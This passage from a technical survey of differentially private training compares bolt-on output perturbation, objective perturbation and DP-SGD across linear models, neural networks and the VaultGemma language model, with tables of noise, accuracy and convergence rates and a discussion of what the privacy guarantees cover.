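In the convex case, the bolt-on sensitivity is $2kL\eta/b$, so it grows with the number of passes $k$ and shrinks with the batch size $b$. Wu and colleagues tested both effects on MNIST with a total epsilon of 4 and $\delta = 0$. The noise lengths in the table come from this formula, using 50 weights, a step size of $1/\sqrt{60{,}000}$ and an epsilon of 0.4 for each of the ten models.

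| Passes | Batch size | Average length of the noise | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.71 |

Accuracy fell when the noise became 20 times as large and recovered when larger batches removed most of the increase. The last run still had twice as much noise as the first, but its longer training probably made up for the difference.

#### Code and running time

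Bismarck runs each pass as a database function written in C, and a Python program starts the passes one after another. The bolt-on approach needed about ten lines of Python to add noise after the last pass. The older methods needed dozens of lines of C, because the noise had to go inside the function that updates the weights. For the older methods, Wu and colleagues also had to write some of the random number generators in C, whereas a standard Python library already contained the ones the bolt-on approach used.

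The bolt-on approach took about as long as ordinary SGD. The older methods took two to three times as long over 20 passes with a batch size of 10, and up to six times as long over one pass with a batch size of 1. They are slower because they draw a random vector at every step. Larger batches mean fewer steps, so the difference practically disappeared at a batch size of 500. It also mattered less for datasets of 149 to 447 gigabytes, which did not fit in memory, because reading from disk took most of the time for every method.

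These timings are of little use for predicting the running time of DP-SGD on neural networks. There, the main extra work is usually computing or measuring a separate gradient for each example, which larger batches do not remove.

#### Two limits of the accuracy results

Wu and colleagues did not test DP-SGD with the moments accountant, and they cite Abadi and colleagues only as related work. The 2014 method uses advanced composition, which gives an epsilon of 27 for a run where tight accounting gives 0.94. With modern accounting, it would have needed far less noise, so the tests show an advantage over the 2013 and 2014 methods but not over current DP-SGD.

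The second limit affects the strongly convex tests, where mistakenly dividing by the batch size made the noise up to 50 times too small. This error did not affect the older methods, which add noise to a batch's average gradient, where dividing by the batch size is correct.

When Wu and colleagues raised the batch size from 50 to 200 for strongly convex models, accuracy rose almost to that of ordinary SGD, but the same error explains at least part of this gain. The error does not affect the convex tests, and the bolt-on approach was more accurate than the older methods in those tests too.

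### Convergence rates

Wu and colleagues also compared how fast the error shrinks as the dataset grows. The rates in the table are for the gap between the training loss and its minimum, with epsilon and delta fixed and constant factors omitted. The last column also omits logarithmic factors.

| Loss | Bolt-on approach | 2014 method, constant number of passes | 2014 method, about $m$ passes |
|---|---|---|---|
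| Convex | $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{m}$ | $\sqrt{d}\,\log^{3/2} m/\sqrt{m}$ | $\sqrt{d}/m$ |
| Strongly convex | $\sqrt{d}\,\log m/m$ | $d\,\log^2 m/m$ | $d/m^2$ |

The bolt-on rates are better than those of the 2014 method when both make only a few passes, although Wu and colleagues proved the bolt-on rates for a single pass. The last column shows the best rates that any differentially private algorithm can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors. For a convex loss with 50 weights and 10,000 records, the bolt-on formula gives 0.07 and the optimal one gives 0.0007, but reaching the optimal rate takes about 100 million gradient computations, compared with 10,000 for the bolt-on method.

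That hundredfold difference is in the training loss. The difference in test accuracy may be much smaller, because even without privacy, no method can guarantee that the error on new data falls faster than about $1/\sqrt{m}$ for general convex losses.

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ in the convex bolt-on rate comes partly from the choice of step size. Wu and colleagues used the step size that gives the best bound for SGD without noise. A smaller step size slows training but also lowers the sensitivity, and balancing the two effects improves the rate to $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{m}$.

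In the proof for the strongly convex case, noise is added to the average of all the weights from one pass. The sensitivity of that average can be up to about $1 + \ln m$ times the value given by the paper's formula. The rate in the table still holds after this correction because it already contains a factor of $\log m$.

### Linear models with tighter accounting

Chen and colleagues compared DP-SGD under the moments accountant with their version of output perturbation, which counts the randomness of a record's position toward the privacy guarantee. They also tested a close equivalent of the bolt-on approach with numerically computed sensitivity. They trained logistic regressions and support vector machines on five datasets, four with about 40,000 to 50,000 records each and one with 4.9 million.

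Their output perturbation method was better than the alternatives, or about as good, at every epsilon they tested. Its advantage was largest at small epsilons, where the privacy guarantee is strict and DP-SGD was much less accurate. At larger epsilons, DP-SGD's accuracy jumped almost to that of a model trained without privacy.

Two details of the design make the comparison with DP-SGD less conclusive. Chen and colleagues used batches of 4,000 records for their own method but only $\sqrt{m}$ for DP-SGD, about 200 for the four smaller datasets, and larger batches might have improved DP-SGD's results. They also favored DP-SGD by trying several run lengths at each epsilon to improve its results, which a developer could not do on private data without further privacy loss.

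The accountant may also have contributed to the sudden jump. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues checked values of $\lambda$ only up to 32. At delta = $10^{-8}$, which Chen and colleagues used for the smaller datasets, an accountant with that cap cannot give an epsilon below $\ln(10^8)/32 = 0.58$, however much noise the developer adds. Current accountants do not have this limit.

Chen and colleagues measured running time on samples of 50,000 to 250,000 records. Their method was as fast as objective perturbation, the fastest method they tested.

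#### Objective perturbation and the cost of tuning

Objective perturbation adds noise before training instead of after it. The developer adds enough regularisation and a random linear term $\langle b, w\rangle$ to the training loss, where $b$ is a vector of Gaussian noise, and releases the weights that minimise the result. The original privacy proof required the exact minimiser. Iyengar and colleagues introduced a method in 2019 that removed this requirement.

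Earlier comparisons with DP-SGD disagreed. According to Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, two studies found that DP-SGD was often more accurate, while Iyengar and colleagues reported the opposite. Redberg and colleagues suspected that which method is more accurate depends on whether the privacy budget covers choosing the settings.

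They therefore tested DP-SGD twice. The first time, they tried ten step sizes and kept the best one, without counting the privacy lost in the search. The second time, they tried a random number of step sizes, about 15 on average, and used a published theorem on private selection to set the extra noise for each run. Objective perturbation needs no such correction for tuning the optimiser's settings, such as step size, because once the developer has drawn the random term, any optimiser that gets close enough to the minimum gives the same privacy guarantee.

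Each figure in the table is the average test accuracy over ten trials at delta = $10^{-5}$. Adult is a set of census records, and Synthetic-L is an artificial dataset with few features.

| Dataset | Epsilon | DP-SGD, free tuning | Objective perturbation | DP-SGD, tuning included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 93.9% | 90.1% | 77.3% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 95.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
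| Adult | 0.1 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.5% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.2% | 84.0% | 83.7% |

DP-SGD was the most accurate method when tuning did not count toward the privacy budget and the least accurate when it did. At epsilon = 8, the choice hardly mattered. At epsilon = 0.1, counting tuning toward the budget lowered DP-SGD's accuracy by 3 points on Adult and by more than 16 on Synthetic-L.

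The size of this loss depends on how the experiment was set up. The step sizes ranged from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-1}$, and a developer with a good first guess could search a narrower range or skip the search. Redberg and colleagues also point out that they used Rényi accounting throughout, because the best theorem on private selection requires it, although tighter accountants exist for DP-SGD. However, they tuned only the step size, and tuning the batch size and the number of passes as well would probably have used more of the privacy budget.

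Objective perturbation also takes less computing time for this class of models. Redberg and colleagues proved that, for linear models with smooth losses, it can reach the optimal error on $m$ records with about $m \log m$ gradient computations, compared with $m^2$ for DP-SGD. For 10,000 records, that is roughly 92,000 computations instead of 100 million. In practice, developers run DP-SGD for far fewer steps than that, and in these experiments it made 60 passes over the data.

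Some forms of output perturbation let a developer tune the optimiser without extra privacy loss, because they release something close to the exact minimiser, which is the same for every optimiser. The convex bolt-on algorithm lacks this advantage because it stops after a fixed number of passes, and both its final weights and its sensitivity depend on the step size. If a developer compares several noiseless runs on the private data and adds noise only to the best one, the sensitivity bound does not cover that choice.

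#### When the number of features is close to the number of records

Most error bounds for private linear models assume many more records than features. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, calculated the errors of output perturbation, objective perturbation and DP-SGD when both numbers grow together, as in genetic data. Their formulas include the constant factors that ordinary convergence rates leave out.

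Let $r = d/m$ be the number of features per record, with $r < 1$. Adding noise with standard deviation $\nu$ to each final weight increases the average squared error per weight by $\nu^2$, whatever the value of $r$. In objective perturbation, the effect of noise with standard deviation $\nu$ depends on the data. For linear regression in the limit of squared loss and vanishing regularisation, it increases the squared error by

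$$\frac{r^2}{(1-r)^3}\,\nu^2 .$$

This is $0.014\nu^2$ with ten records per feature, $2\nu^2$ with two, and $810\nu^2$ when $r = 0.9$. With few records, the data barely determine the weights in some directions, so a small random push moves the minimiser a long way in those directions.

These figures cannot be used to rank the two methods, because the same $\nu$ gives a different epsilon in each. The limit is also only a guide, since the privacy guarantee for objective perturbation requires bounded gradients and some regularisation. Dwork and colleagues found that neither method is always better under realistic settings and equal privacy. At many privacy levels, the ranking changes with the ratio of features to records. Earlier theory had suggested that objective perturbation was generally better.

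Their results for DP-SGD cover only modified versions of the usual losses and a number of steps that stays fixed as the dataset grows, so they do not show conclusively how DP-SGD compares with the other two methods in long training runs.

### Neural networks in 2016

Output perturbation has seldom been a practical alternative to DP-SGD for neural networks trained from scratch on private data, because a usable bound on the sensitivity of the final weights is rarely available. Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at delta = $10^{-5}$.

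| Epsilon | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | not reported |
| 2 | 95% | 67% |
| 4 | not reported | 70% |
| 8 | 97% | 73% |
| No privacy | 98.3% | 80% |

The MNIST network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Before training it, Abadi and colleagues used a private form of principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each image from 784 pixels to 60 features. This step used part of the privacy budget, but it raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points and made training almost ten times as fast. At epsilon = 2, accuracy was 95% with private PCA and about 92.5% with a random projection, which uses none of this budget.

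"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" varied one setting at a time at epsilon = 2 and found that a wider hidden layer did not reduce accuracy, even though it has more weights and noise is added to the gradient for each one. The paper suggests that larger networks may tolerate noise better. The private models were nearly as accurate on test images as on training images, whereas the gap for the ordinary network widened as training continued.

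The CIFAR-10 results depended on public data. Abadi and colleagues first trained the network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different images and classes, which they treated as public. They then froze the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and trained only the later layers on the private CIFAR-10 images. The same procedure without privacy reached the 80% accuracy shown in the table. Training the whole network on CIFAR-10 without privacy gave 86%, and the best networks of the time reached about 96.5%. With their DP-SGD settings, the time for one pass through the training data rose from about 40 to 180 seconds.

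Abadi and colleagues mention that the convex models of Wu and colleagues reached 83% accuracy on MNIST. A neural network can fit the digits more closely than a linear classifier, and the two groups defined neighbouring datasets differently, so the comparison doesn't show that noise at every step is better than noise at the end. It does show that DP-SGD has a practical advantage, because it lets the developer use a better model.

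### Language models trained with DP-SGD

By 2025, Google had used DP-SGD to train a language model with a billion weights from scratch. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest language model with public weights and a DP guarantee for its entire training. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as its earlier Gemma 2 models.

Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Each step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the run processed about 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of the dataset. Sinha and colleagues kept the sequences short so that they could use such large batches.

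DP-SGD can work with so many weights because the batches are so large. The noise multiplier was 0.614, so the noise added to each sum of gradients was typically about 19,000 times as long as the clipping threshold $C$. Averaging over the batch divides this by 518,000, which reduces the noise to about $0.04C$. With the same multiplier and the batch of 600 that Abadi and colleagues used on MNIST, the noise would be about $32C$, while the average clipped gradient is at most $C$ long.

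Choosing the settings by trial and error would take a great deal of computation at this scale, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the final loss from the size of the model, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. For each combination of model size and noise, they trained with seven step sizes and fitted a curve to find the best one. The predicted loss for the final model was within 1% of the actual loss.

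#### What the guarantee covers

VaultGemma has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The protected record is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or a person. A long document fills several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. By the general rule for groups of records, epsilon rises to 14 for a passage that appears in seven sequences, which is very weak protection.

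Neighbouring datasets in this guarantee differ in one sequence, which is empty in one of them. For swapping one text for another, the general conversion gives an epsilon of 4. Delta is close to one divided by the number of sequences (13 trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion), but the usual advice is to choose a much smaller delta. The guarantee does not cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and which Google had built without differential privacy.

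Sinha and colleagues also tested how much training text the model could repeat. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or nearly exact matches, whereas every Gemma model trained without DP had memorised some passages. This result is reassuring about copying, but the test does not measure weaker leaks, such as revealing whether a passage was in the training data.

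#### The gap to ordinary models

The next table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without DP, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
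| SIQA, questions about social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Even by that standard the results are mixed, since VaultGemma scored higher than GPT-2 on three of their six shared tests and lower on the other three. VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on TriviaQA. Differential privacy may especially hurt recall of facts that appear in only a few training texts, because it limits how much a model can learn from any one of them.

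Later tests of longer answers also found a loss of factual accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures the share of correct statements in generated texts. On questions about AI, VaultGemma averaged 43%, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 40%, hardly more than GPT-2's 39%, while Gemma 3 averaged 50%.

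Some of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from improvements unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2 series. A cleaner test would train the same model twice on the same data, once with clipping and noise and once without.

#### Private fine-tuning of public models

Most developers don't have the computing resources for batches of half a million sequences. *DP-SelFT* (2026) notes that private training of language models to generate synthetic text can require large batches and long schedules. Starting from a model trained on public data and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning takes less compute. DP-SelFT also restricts the noisy updates to selected parts of the model. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a code-completion model so that it can adapt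 to a user's or a project's private code.

Image generation has changed in the same way. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), early private diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, were trained entirely on private data with DP-SGD. The dominant method now is to train them on public images first and then fine-tune them privately for fewer steps. Some versions run DP-SGD on compressed representations of the images, which reduces computation and the number of dimensions. Others use a differentially private query to choose public images similar to the private ones for the first stage.

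Sinha and colleagues warn that calling a fine-tuned model private can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal information from the public text, and private fine-tuning does not remove that information.
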